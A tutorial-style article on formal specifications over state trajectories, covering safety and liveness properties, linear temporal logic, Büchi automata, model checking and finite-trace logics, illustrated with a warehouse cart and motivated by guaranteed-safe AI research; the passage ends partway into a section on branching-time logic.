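# Formal specifications over state trajectories for AI-controlled systems

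## States, trajectories and what it means to satisfy a specification

A formal specification over state trajectories is a mathematical condition on how a system changes over time. The ordinary English requirement "The robot never touches a person" becomes a formal specification once someone defines "touching" and writes the condition in a language whose rules determine, for every possible course of events, whether it holds. A program can then check it. Computer scientists began to classify and prove such conditions in the 1970s to show that programs stay correct when several processes run at once. Control engineers now use them to design controllers for machines that must work despite disturbances.

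The idea has gained ground in AI safety because tests alone miss some failures. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) pointed out that users found ways round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite several months of detailed evaluation. They proposed that developers of safety-critical systems should supply a quantitative guarantee, built from a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. In its call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) offered funding for formal languages that could express, among other things, "specifications about state-trajectories".

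### From states to traces

A state is a full description, within some model, of a system and its surroundings at one moment. For a cart that carries goods round a warehouse, a state might consist of the cart's position and speed, the positions of the people nearby and whether the cart is docked. The model would leave out irrelevant details, such as the colour of the cart's paint. An action is anything the controller can choose to do, here an amount of acceleration or braking, and a policy is the rule the controller uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A world model describes how states change in response to actions and chance. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states or, in continuous time, a function from time to states. It may be finite or infinite.

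Control engineers write the step from one state to the next as an equation. Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the form

x(k+1) = f(k, x(k), u(k)) + d(k)

where x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) the input that the controller picks and f the known dynamics. The last term, d(k), is a disturbance, such as the effect of a slippery floor, about which the engineer knows only that it stays within some bound. Since the disturbance can take many values, one controller and one starting state give rise to a whole set of trajectories, and a guarantee has to cover all of them.

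A specification rarely needs the whole state. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false in a single state, such as "the cart is docked", and a labelling function assigns to each state the atomic propositions that are true in it. Applying the labelling function at every step turns a trajectory into a trace. Fusco and Aldini (2025) note in *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for the Analysis of Finite-Trace Properties in Concurrent Systems* that this is convenient because a trace is a string over an alphabet, so a condition on behaviour becomes a pattern in strings and the mathematics of formal languages applies to it. Traces can also record actions, or measured quantities such as a distance in metres. However, a specification cannot depend on anything the trace leaves out. If the only label about people is "someone is within 3.5 m", an approach to 3 m and a collision produce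 the same trace.

### A warehouse cart

Suppose that the cart's sensors record its state once a second, from t=0 to t=5, with these readings:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest person (m) | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Speed (m/s) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Docked | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The warehouse has three requirements:

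- R1: the distance never falls below 2 m.
- R2: whenever the distance is under 3.5 m, the speed falls to 0.5 m/s or less within 2 seconds.
- R3: the cart eventually docks.

The logged trajectory satisfies all of them. The smallest distance is 2.5 m, which is 0.5 m more than R1 requires. R2 applies at t=2 and t=3, when the distance is under 3.5 m. The cart is moving at 1.0 m/s at t=2 and 0.4 m/s at t=3, and the second reading meets the deadline for both times. The cart then speeds up to 0.8 m/s, which R2 permits because it requires only one slow reading. The warehouse may have meant the cart to stay slow. R3 holds because the cart docks at t=5. The log has only one reading a second, so these results cover six instants, and the cart may have come closer than 2.5 m between readings.

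In its simplest form, a specification is the set of trajectories that its author accepts. Ait Si and colleagues build such sets for a fixed number of steps. If X is the set of all states, the cart's log is an element of X⁶, the set of all sequences of six states. R1 is the intersection of six sets, one for each time from t=0 to t=5, each containing the sequences whose state at that time keeps the distance. R3 is a union, because docking at any one of the six times is enough. A trajectory satisfies the specification if it belongs to the set. A system satisfies it if every trajectory the system can produce, under any disturbance, belongs to the set. In symbols this is ξ ⊆ ψ, where ξ is the set of the system's trajectories and ψ is the specification. The cart's log is one member of ξ and lies in R1, but this doesn't establish that the system satisfies R1, because a person stepping out from behind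 a shelf would produce a different trajectory.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, apply the same containment rule to computer programs, but they use infinite sequences and extend a run that stops by repeating its last state forever. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, defend infinite sequences even for monitoring, where only a finite beginning is ever seen, because they argue that the behaviour continues after the observation ends. Fusco and Aldini note that researchers have found finite traces a better fit in many applied settings. The choice can change a verdict. Suppose the log had stopped at t=2, with the cart 3 m from a person and moving at 1.0 m/s. R2 fails if the run ends there and the last state repeats, but it is undecided if the log is the beginning of a longer run, because the cart may still slow down in the next two seconds.

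### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the requirements on a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. The paper's first example of safety is a message buffer shared by a producer process and a consumer process. The producer must never add to a full buffer, and the consumer must never take from an empty one. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that he was generalising two notions from Robert Floyd's work on programs that run to an end. Partial correctness means that the program can stop only with a correct result, and termination means that it does stop. Lamport took the new names from Petri nets, a notation for concurrent processes. He defined safety formally in 1984, and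 Alpern and Schneider defined liveness formally a year later.

Their definitions are short. Let P be a property, that is, a set of infinite sequences of states. Write σ for an infinite sequence and σᵢ for its first i states. P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P implies that, for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite continuation β.

Every violation has thus occurred by some identifiable moment, and nothing that comes later can repair it. P is a liveness property if

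for every finite sequence α there is an infinite β such that αβ ∈ P.

Here no finite beginning is ever beyond repair.

R1 is a safety property because a single reading under 2 m violates it permanently. R3 is a liveness property because, however many seconds pass without docking, the cart could still dock in the next one. The definition covers all sequences of states, including ones this cart could never produce, so even a log of a cart that has lost its wheels does not violate R3.

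R2 is a safety property because it has a deadline, even though it reads like a promise that something good will happen. If the cart comes within 3.5 m of someone and its measured speed is above 0.5 m/s in that reading and the next two, R2 has failed, and anyone can identify the second at which it failed. Without the deadline, the requirement would be "whenever the cart comes close, it eventually slows down", which is a liveness property. "The cart docks within ten minutes" is also a safety property because of its time limit. Engineers who want to be able to prove a failure from a log therefore have a reason to write time limits into requirements.

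A finite log can still confirm R3, as the docking at t=5 does. Amjad and colleagues build their theory on "definitive prefixes", finite beginnings of a trajectory that determine whether a property holds, however the trajectory continues. Some requirements have no such prefix. For example, no finite log can confirm or refute that the cart returns to its dock again and again, forever.

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "the cart eventually docks, and at every moment before that it keeps at least 2 m from people". The cart can visibly violate this requirement by coming too close to someone. It also violates the requirement if it never docks, but then there is no identifiable moment of failure. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

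For a property P, let P̄ be the set of sequences whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P together with every sequence outside P̄. A sequence in both P̄ and L must be in P, and every member of P is in both, so the intersection of P̄ and L is exactly P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α is in P, it is also in L. If none is, then every continuation of α is outside P̄ and therefore in L.

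For the cart, P̄ is "no approach under 2 m happens before docking", which a cart can satisfy by keeping its distance and driving around forever. L is "the cart eventually docks, or at some time comes closer than 2 m". The second clause appears because the construction counts any trajectory that has broken the safety half as satisfying the liveness half. Replacing L with R3 alone gives the same intersection, so the split is not unique.

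Alpern and Schneider's own proof uses topology. If two runs count as close when they share a long beginning, safety properties are exactly the closed sets and liveness properties exactly the dense ones. Amjad and colleagues re-proved the theorem from their definitive prefixes and checked every step with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The 1985 paper also shows that, as long as there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. R1, for example, is equivalent to the pair "R1 holds, or the cart ends up parked in bay A forever" and "R1 holds, or the cart ends up parked in bay B forever", because no cart can end up in both bays. But no finite log could ever violate either half, so someone who split a requirement this way could not catch violations by checking the halves separately.

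The distinction between safety and liveness properties has lasted because they need different proofs. A safety proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every possible step preserves, and that implies the requirement. For R1, "the distance is at least 2 m" is not enough by itself, because a cart 2.1 m from a person and heading towards them at 2 m/s breaks it within a second. If people stand still, "the distance is at least 2 m plus the braking distance" is a better candidate. R2 also depends on the past, and Lamport handles such cases by adding variables to the state. Here the added variable can be a counter of the fast readings since the cart last came close without yet having slowed, including the close reading itself. R2 then becomes the invariant that the counter never reaches three. A liveness proof instead needs a quantity that cannot fall forever, such as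 the number of whole metres left on the route, and an argument that it keeps falling until the cart docks.

AI researchers often use "safety" more broadly. Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that they use the word for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, not in Alpern and Schneider's strict sense. If the cart carried blood to an operating theatre, its safety specification could well include R3, although R3 is a liveness property.

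### From yes or no to a number

A set of trajectories yields a yes or a no. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted degrees as well, because a world model usually involves chance, and the best claim available may be an upper bound on the probability of harm. Their formal definition starts from a set S of world states, a set A of actions and a set O of observations. A policy π chooses actions in the light of past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state:

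m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

Here Δ stands for probability distributions and 𝒫 for sets of them. Using a set leaves room for ignorance on top of chance. A modeller who does not know how likely a person is to step into the aisle, but is sure that the probability is between 1 and 5 per cent, can have the model return every distribution in that range. With Π for the set of all policies and M for the set of all world models, a safety specification is a function

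ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]

and a verifier V_ψ is an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a set of possible values. A guaranteed safe AI system is then a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V_ψ⟩ for which V_ψ(π, m) lies in some permissible set, for instance within the values above 0.9999.

Any specification of the simpler kind fits this form. For a set P of trajectories, let ψ(π, m) be the lowest probability, over everything that m allows, that the trajectory falls in P. If P is R1, a value of 0.999 means that at least 999 trips in 1,000 keep their distance on average, even under the model's least favourable assumptions. Because ψ depends on the policy and the model as a whole, the form also covers hyperproperties, which are conditions on how trajectories compare with one another. ψ is deliberately capped at 1. Machine-learning researchers usually express goals as reward functions, scores for the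 system to maximise, which can grow without limit. Dalrymple and colleagues allow only bounded reward functions, so that a system can satisfy a specification completely and gains nothing by going further.

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) proves that quantitative properties, which assign a value to each trace, can also be split into safety and liveness parts. In one of its examples, about a system's response time, the safety part checks that the longest response time stays within a permitted bound, and the liveness part tracks the average response time as long as that bound is met.

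Any result the verifier returns is relative to the model m. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of how model error lowers confidence in a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of at least (1−ε)ⁿ in the real outcome. With ε = 0.001, that is 99.5 per cent for the cart's five-second trip and practically zero for an eight-hour shift of 28,800 seconds.

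*Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects to the definition itself because it depends on the model. The paper argues that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the agent's class of world models is structurally wrong. It also objects that the definition is static, since it ignores how a learning system's beliefs settle over time. The proposed replacement counts a system as safe only if all the behaviours that persist under its learning are safe. The paper's logical point about models is sound, because a proof about m carries over to the world only if m allows what actually happens. But in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, the model can belong to the people doing the verification rather than to the agent, so they can audit it. The framework also requires the model to include every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too much.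 The proposed replacement also depends on a model, because it contains a term for the true environment, which anyone checking a system against it must describe.

### What one can ask of a formula, and at what cost

Engineers ask several questions about a formula, and the answers can differ. The easiest question is whether a given trajectory satisfies the formula, as with the cart's log above. In verification, engineers check whether every trajectory of a system satisfies the formula. Verification is called model checking when an algorithm decides this for a given model.

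A formula is satisfiable if some trajectory satisfies it. Checking this catches mistakes in the requirements before anyone builds anything. If the only dock stands 1 m from a desk where someone always sits, for example, R1 and R3 contradict each other. Synthesis is the harder problem of finding a controller that makes the formula true whatever the surroundings do. R1 is satisfiable, because a trajectory in the log satisfies it, but if people can walk towards the cart faster than it can back away, no controller can guarantee it. The warehouse would then have to add an assumption about how people move or accept a weaker rule, such as one about the cart's speed when someone is near. Ait Si and colleagues quantify what a controller can guarantee by looking for the largest bound on the disturbance at which some controller, within its input limits, still keeps every trajectory inside the specification.

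Computer scientists grade such problems by how the time or memory needed grows, in the worst case, with the size n of the input.

- A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below a fixed power of n, such as n³, and researchers usually count such problems as tractable.
- PSPACE contains the problems for which the memory needed stays below a fixed power of n, although the running time may be exponential.
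- EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in n, so that one more element in the input can double the work or worse.
- 2EXPTIME allows a second exponential on top of that, as in 2^(2ⁿ), which for n=6 is already about 18 billion billion.
- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, however long it runs.

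Each of the four classes contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time solution. Most expect the same is true of PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. The classes describe worst-case difficulty, which depends heavily on what n measures. A formula may be only a line long while the system it applies to is enormous, since twenty yes-or-no variables already give about a million states.

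Verification also depends on what the verifier can access. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a verifier that can only run an agent and observe its behavior. If the verifier omits even one context that the agent could reach, it cannot distinguish a safe agent from one that behaves perfectly in every other context but misbehaves in that one. The verifier must therefore test every reachable context. A verifier that can read the agent's description, such as the architecture and weights of a language model, can analyze that description instead. For a bounded version of the problem, the paper shows that deciding whether the agent is unsafe is in PSPACE. This result limits the memory needed, but the running time could still be impractically long.

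## Linear temporal logic and how it is checked

A set of trajectories defines a requirement precisely, but no one can list every member of an infinite set. Linear temporal logic (LTL) provides short formulas that each stand for such a set. Amir Pnueli introduced LTL to computer science for programs that are not meant to stop. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), he observed that the usual notion of correctness assumed a program with a beginning, an end and a result. An operating system is not supposed to halt and has no final result, so it is correct if it responds to every request.

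Pnueli and Nissim Francez had earlier described such behaviour with explicit time variables, as in "for every time t₁ there is a later time t₂". In 1977 Pnueli judged these variables too powerful because they obscured which features of time a proof needs. He replaced them with two operators from tense logic, a branch of philosophical logic. F p means that p is true now or at some later time, and G p means that p is true now and at all later times. "Every request is eventually answered" becomes G(request → F answer). The operators order events but do not measure the time between them, and Pnueli set aside whether an answer takes 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds.

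### Grammar and semantics

Later versions of LTL added operators for "next" and "until". Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Verification*, use this grammar, in which p is any atomic proposition:

φ ::= true | false | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The signs ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and", and "or" (∨) and "implies" (→) are abbreviations built from them. A formula is true or false at each step of an infinite trace π = π₀π₁π₂…, where πᵢ is the set of atomic propositions true at step i. Write π, i ⊨ φ for "φ holds at step i of π". The main clauses are:

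- π, i ⊨ p if p is in πᵢ.
- π, i ⊨ ¬φ if φ does not hold at step i.
- π, i ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if both φ and ψ hold at step i.
- π, i ⊨ X φ ("next φ") if φ holds at step i+1.
- π, i ⊨ φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") if there is some j ≥ i such that ψ holds at step j, and φ holds at every step k with i ≤ k < j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. F φ ("eventually φ") is short for true U φ and holds at step i if φ holds at some step j ≥ i. G φ ("always φ") is short for ¬F¬φ and holds at step i if φ holds at every step j ≥ i.

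For the warehouse cart, let *breach* mean "the distance is under 2 m", *close* mean "the distance is under 3.5 m" and *slow* mean "the speed is at most 0.5 m/s". R1 is G ¬breach and R3 is F docked. The mixed requirement from the previous section, that the cart docks and keeps its distance until then, is ¬breach U docked. Since "until" requires its right-hand side to happen, a cart that keeps its distance forever but never docks violates this formula. The weaker formula (¬breach U docked) ∨ G ¬breach keeps the safety part but doesn't require the cart to dock. Esparza and colleagues use the same pattern to require that a process enters its critical section, where it uses a shared resource, only after it has tried to.

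Operators can be nested. GF p means that p is true infinitely often, which suits a robot that must keep returning to a room. FG p means that p is always true from some step onwards, which suits a system that must eventually stabilise. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) gives the example G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)), which means that whenever a robot is at street 5, it must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. The "until" also requires the robot to reach house 4.

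The meaning of "next" (X) depends on how the trajectory is converted into a trace. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), a new step starts only when an atomic proposition changes. The paper's example robot must satisfy G(kitchen → X room), which it does by driving straight from the kitchen to the meeting room. If engineers instead sampled its position every second, a robot that spent ten seconds in the kitchen would violate the formula, because the step after "kitchen" would usually be "kitchen" again. Continuous time has no next instant, so *pyspect* (Munhoz Arfvidsson, Hadjiloizou and colleagues, 2025) drops X from the language in that setting.

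### Evaluating R2 by hand

Without its two-second deadline, R2 becomes "whenever the cart is close to someone, it is eventually slow", or G(close → F slow). LTL needs an infinite trace, so we assume the cart stays docked after t=5 and its last state repeats forever.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| slow | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
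| F slow | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| close → F slow | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The third row is easiest to fill in from right to left. F slow holds at a step if slow is true there or F slow holds at the next step. F slow holds from t=5 on, so it also holds at every earlier step. The implication in the last row fails only where *close* is true and F slow is false. Since F slow is never false, the implication holds at every step and the trace satisfies the formula.

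The untimed formula is much weaker than R2. Suppose the cart had passed the person at 1.0 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s at t=3. R2 would fail at t=4, after three fast readings in a row, but G(close → F slow) would still hold because the cart stands still after docking. With one step per second, LTL can express the original deadline as G(close → (slow ∨ X slow ∨ XX slow)). A ten-minute deadline written this way would need up to 600 nested X's.

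### From formulas to automata

Checking a formula against every trajectory of a system requires a finite representation of the infinite set of traces that satisfy the formula, such as a Büchi automaton. The automaton has finitely many states, reads a trace one step at a time, and moves between states according to which atomic propositions are true at that step. Some states are accepting, and a run is accepting if it visits an accepting state infinitely often.

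Two states are enough for "every request is eventually answered":

```
             request and no answer
 --> ((IDLE)) ----------------------> (WAITING)
        ^                                 |
        +---------------------------------+
                      answer
```

The double brackets mark the accepting state. The automaton stays in IDLE unless it reads a request without an answer, and it stays in WAITING until an answer comes. If some request never gets an answer, the run stays in WAITING from then on and visits IDLE only finitely often. For the cart, *close* is the request and *slow* is the answer. The automaton stays in IDLE at t=0 and t=1, moves to WAITING at t=2, returns to IDLE at t=3 and stays there forever, so it accepts.

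An algorithm can construct such an automaton from any LTL formula. Each state is essentially a set of formulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. Here the initial set contains only G(close → F slow). A step with *close* but not *slow* adds F slow to the set, and a later step with *slow* removes it. Only these two sets arise, so the automaton has two states, IDLE for the initial set and WAITING for the set that also contains F slow.

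The general construction rests on one equivalence:

φ U ψ holds now exactly if ψ holds now, or φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step.

The second option could postpone ψ forever. To prevent this, the automaton tracks the "until" formulas whose right-hand side has yet to become true, and it accepts only if none of them stays pending forever. A formula with n subformulas has up to 2ⁿ sets of subformulas. Esparza and colleagues report that, with this tracking included, the automaton needs at most about n·2ⁿ states, and that no translation can avoid exponential growth in general. Many formulas need far fewer states than this bound. For example, G(close → F slow) has five subformulas and hence 32 possible sets, but its automaton uses only two states.

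### Model checking step by step

A system satisfies a formula if none of its trajectories violates it, so the algorithm looks for one that does. Take a simplified cart with four states, starting in *cruise*:

| State | True propositions | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| cruise | none | cruise, meet, dock |
| meet | close | brake, cruise |
| brake | close, slow | cruise |
| dock | slow, docked | dock |

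The transition from *meet* back to *cruise* represents a person who steps away before the cart has braked, whereupon the cart cancels the braking.

**Negate the formula.** The negation of G(close → F slow) is F(close ∧ G ¬slow), which means that at some time the cart is close to someone and is never slow from then on.

**Translating the negation into a Büchi automaton.** The automaton also has two states, SEARCH and ALARM. It can stay in SEARCH on any input, and it may move to ALARM when it reads *close* without *slow*. ALARM is accepting, and the automaton can stay there only while *slow* is false. The automaton is nondeterministic, so a single trace can have several runs, and the trace is accepted if at least one of them is accepting.

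A deterministic Büchi automaton, which has at most one run for each trace, cannot do this job. If the cart were always close to someone, the negated formula would mean "*slow* is true only finitely often". *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* (Vardi, 1996) proves that no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces in which some event occurs finitely often. If one existed, enough steps without the event would bring it to an accepting state. After one step with the event, more steps without it would bring it to an accepting state again, and so on. Because the automaton has finitely many states, it would be in the same accepting state at two of these moments. Repeating the steps between them forever would produce a trace that the automaton accepts, although the event occurs in it infinitely often.

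The algorithm forms the product of the cart and the automaton, which runs the two side by side. A state of the product is a pair such as (meet, SEARCH), and there are 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. A step is possible if the cart can take it and the automaton can read the propositions of the cart's current state.

Because the product is finite, an accepting run must keep returning to the same accepting pair. The algorithm therefore searches for an accepting cycle, which is a path from a pair containing ALARM back to itself, where that pair is reachable from the start. In this example, (cruise, SEARCH) leads to (meet, SEARCH) and then to (cruise, ALARM), which has a transition to itself.

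**Return the counterexample.** Dropping the automaton's half of each pair gives the trajectory *cruise*, *meet*, then *cruise* forever. The cart comes close to a person, the person steps away, and the cart never slows down. A counterexample always consists of a finite beginning and a loop, so the program can print it even though the trajectory is infinite.

The engineer now has to decide what is at fault. If a cart that has started braking should finish braking, the engineer must remove the transition from *meet* to *cruise*. The only reachable pair with ALARM is then (brake, ALARM), from which no move is possible because *slow* is true. There is no accepting cycle, so the formula holds for every trajectory of the model. The engineer might instead object that no real cart cruises forever and check F docked → G(close → F slow). The original design passes this check only because a docked cart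 stands still.

Pnueli's 1977 paper gave a decision procedure for formulas of the form G(p → F q) on finite systems. The procedure deletes every state in which q is true, then looks for an infinite path through the remaining states that starts from a p-state. For the cart, it deletes *brake* and *dock* and finds the same loop. Pnueli accepted only paths on which every process gets a turn infinitely often. In an appendix, he showed how to decide any formula of his logic by comparing two sets of infinite sequences. Esparza and colleagues date the first direct translation from temporal logic to automata to 1983.

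Negating the formula adds a single symbol. The alternative is to translate the original formula into an automaton and then complement it, so that it accepts exactly the traces it used to reject. According to Vardi, complementing an automaton with n states can produce one with roughly 2^(n log n) states.

### What the check costs

Let |M| be the number of states in the system and |φ| the length of the formula. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives the standard time bound as proportional to |M| · 2^|φ|, which is linear in the size of the system and exponential in the length of the formula. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) puts the size of the automaton on the order of |φ| · 2^|φ|. For a formula of length 10, that is about 10,000 states, so the product of the automaton and a system with a million states could have 10 billion states. Doubling the number of system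 states doubles the size of the product, while doubling the length of the formula from 10 to 20 multiplies it by about 2,000.

Researchers disagree about how much the exponential matters. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* calls the bound reasonable because specifications are usually short. *OCTAL* (2022), which proposes using machine learning to aid model checking, argues that even moderately complex specifications can make the product too large for traditional tools. Both can be right, because the bound is a worst case and two formulas of equal length can have automata of very different sizes. In addition, |M| itself is often enormous.

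LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, as Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985. It can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and every other problem in PSPACE reduces to it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PSPACE. Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm need not store the whole product. Naming one pair takes only about log |M| + |φ| bits, and a search that recomputes pairs instead of storing them needs memory proportional to (log |M| + |φ|)². For a million states and a formula of length 10, this is about 900 units instead of 10 billion pairs, but recomputing pairs can take far more time. *Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* (2021) proves that deciding whether a formula holds with probability 1 is also PSPACE-complete for random processes that can split into several copies.

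All these results assume that M is finite. A real cart has a continuous position and speed, so engineers must either group its states into finitely many classes first or use another method. Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues write that automata-based methods work poorly for physical machines when the continuous dynamics matter, when the specification or surroundings change during operation, and when the engineer wants every control input that satisfies the specification instead of a single policy.

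### Finite traces

Many tasks end, so their traces are finite. Researchers in planning and business-process management had long applied LTL formulas to such traces without much discussion of how this changes what the formulas mean. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examined the difference. Its logic, LTLf, has the same grammar as LTL, but its traces have a last step. The right-hand side of an "until" formula must hold by that step, and X φ holds at step i only if there is a step i+1 and φ holds there. At the last step, X p and X ¬p are therefore both false, whereas on an infinite trace exactly one of them is true. The formula ¬X true holds only at the last step, and the paper abbreviates it as *Last*.

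The change from infinite to finite traces matters most for "always eventually p", written GF p. This formula means that p is true infinitely often on an infinite trace, but only that p is true at the last step on a finite one. GF p requires F p to hold at the last step, and p must be true there because no later step exists. Conversely, if p is true at the last step, then F p holds at every step. FG p ("eventually always p") means the same as GF p on a finite trace, but the two differ on an infinite trace that alternates between p and ¬p, where GF p is true and FG p is false.

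For example, GF docked is true of the cart's six-second log, because the cart is docked at t=5, and false of the same log cut off at t=4. A cart that docked a hundred times would fail if it was in the aisle at the last reading, and a cart that docked only at the last reading would pass. An engineer who wants repeated visits on a finite mission has to specify how many or how often. G(close → F slow) keeps its usual meaning, with the end of the trace as an implicit deadline.

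Satisfiability and model checking for LTLf are PSPACE-complete, as for LTL, but LTLf needs only ordinary finite automata, which accept a trace if they are in an accepting state when it ends. Unlike Büchi automata, these can always be made deterministic by the subset construction, in which the new automaton tracks the set of states the old one could be in. Monitors and controller synthesis use deterministic automata. Synthesis from LTL formulas takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

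The subset construction can turn n states into 2ⁿ, and sometimes no smaller deterministic automaton exists. Vardi's example, in the terms used here, is the property "p was true at the nth step from the end". In LTLf this is F(p ∧ X…X Last), with n−1 X's. A nondeterministic automaton needs only n+1 states. It can leave its start state at any step where p is true, and it then checks that the trace has exactly n−1 more steps. It accepts if at least one choice of step passes this check.

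Because the trace may end at any step, the state of a deterministic automaton must record whether p was true at each of the last n steps. There are 2ⁿ such records. If the automaton had fewer states, two different records would lead to the same state. These records differ at some step, and appending the same number of identical steps to both traces can make that step the nth from the end. The automaton would then have to accept one trace and reject the other, even though both end in the same state. For n=20, the nondeterministic automaton has 21 states and the deterministic one at least 1,048,576.

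Translating an LTLf formula into a nondeterministic automaton can produce exponentially many states, and making that automaton deterministic can add a second exponential. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) avoids one of these exponentials by using operators that look back from the end of the trace, such as "previously" in place of "next". The past form can express the same properties, but converting an existing formula takes a lot of computation, so engineers have to write their requirements in the past form from the start. The past form does not help in Vardi's example, which needs 2ⁿ states however the property is written.

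### Properties that LTL cannot express

Suppose a controller must send a heartbeat signal p at every even step (0, 2, 4 and so on), while the signal is optional at odd steps. No LTL formula can express this requirement, but a two-state automaton can check it by alternating between "even" and "odd" states and requiring p in the "even" state. The obvious LTL candidate, p ∧ G(p → XX p), is too strong, because a signal at step 1 would require signals at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on.

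To see why every attempt fails, let wᵢ be the trace in which p is true everywhere except at step i. The heartbeat property holds for wᵢ when i is odd and fails when i is even. But an LTL formula with n X's has the same truth value on all traces wᵢ with i > n. The proof goes through the grammar:

- An atomic proposition depends only on step 0, which is the same in all these traces.
- "Not" and "and" preserve agreement.
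- X φ on wᵢ has the value of φ on wᵢ₋₁, and φ contains one X fewer.
- For φ U ψ, compare wᵢ₊₁ with wᵢ, which is what remains of wᵢ₊₁ after its first step. Assume that φ and ψ each have the same value on both. If φ U ψ holds on wᵢ, then either ψ holds on both traces, or φ holds on both and wᵢ₊₁ satisfies φ U ψ by waiting one more step. If φ U ψ holds on wᵢ₊₁, then either ψ holds on both or the formula already holds on the remainder, which is wᵢ.

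A formula for the heartbeat property would have to change its value with every i, so there is none.

A property is omega-regular if some Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces that have it. The translation described above shows that every LTL property is omega-regular. The converse is false, because the heartbeat property is omega-regular but cannot be expressed in LTL. Engineers can work around this by adding a bit to the system that flips at every step. With that bit as the atomic proposition *even*, the formula G(even → p) expresses the heartbeat property.

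For finite traces, De Giacomo and Vardi instead extend LTLf with regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. In the resulting logic, LDLf, [(true; true)*] p means that p holds after every even number of steps. LDLf can express everything that finite automata can, and its satisfiability and model-checking problems are still PSPACE-complete. For infinite traces, two hardware specification languages, Intel's ForSpec and the industry standard PSL, similarly add regular expressions to LTL.

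First-order logic over sequences offers another way to write the same properties as LTL. It has variables for steps, a "before" relation and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). The untimed R2 becomes

∀x (close(x) → ∃y (y ≥ x ∧ slow(y)))

which is close to the explicit time variables that Pnueli gave up. Hans Kamp showed in 1968 that temporal logic with both past and future operators matches first-order logic over such sequences, and in 1980 Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi showed that the future operators are enough. The heartbeat property is therefore beyond first-order logic too. Monadic second-order logic can express it, because it also has variables for sets of steps, and one such set can play the part of the *even* bit.

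First-order logic and LTL express the same properties, but deciding whether a first-order formula is satisfiable takes far more computation. De Giacomo and Vardi cite a result of Stockmeyer and Meyer about star-free expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and complement. Deciding whether any trace matches such a pattern is non-elementary, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2^(2^(2ⁿ)), bounds the time needed. An algorithm that uses automata has to make its automaton deterministic for each complement, and each time can add another exponential. The same result holds for first-order logic because first-order formulas of similar length can express these patterns, using "not" for complement and "there exists a step at which the first part ends" for sequence. It follows that some short first-order formulas have only enormously long equivalents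 in LTL. An engineer who writes in LTL gives up this brevity but can check satisfiability in PSPACE.

### Branching time

An LTL formula describes a single trajectory, while a formula in computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of all possible futures from a state. Every temporal operator in CTL has a path quantifier, either A ("on every path from here") or E ("on some path from here"). For example, AF docked means that the cart eventually docks on every path, and EF docked means it eventually docks on at least one.

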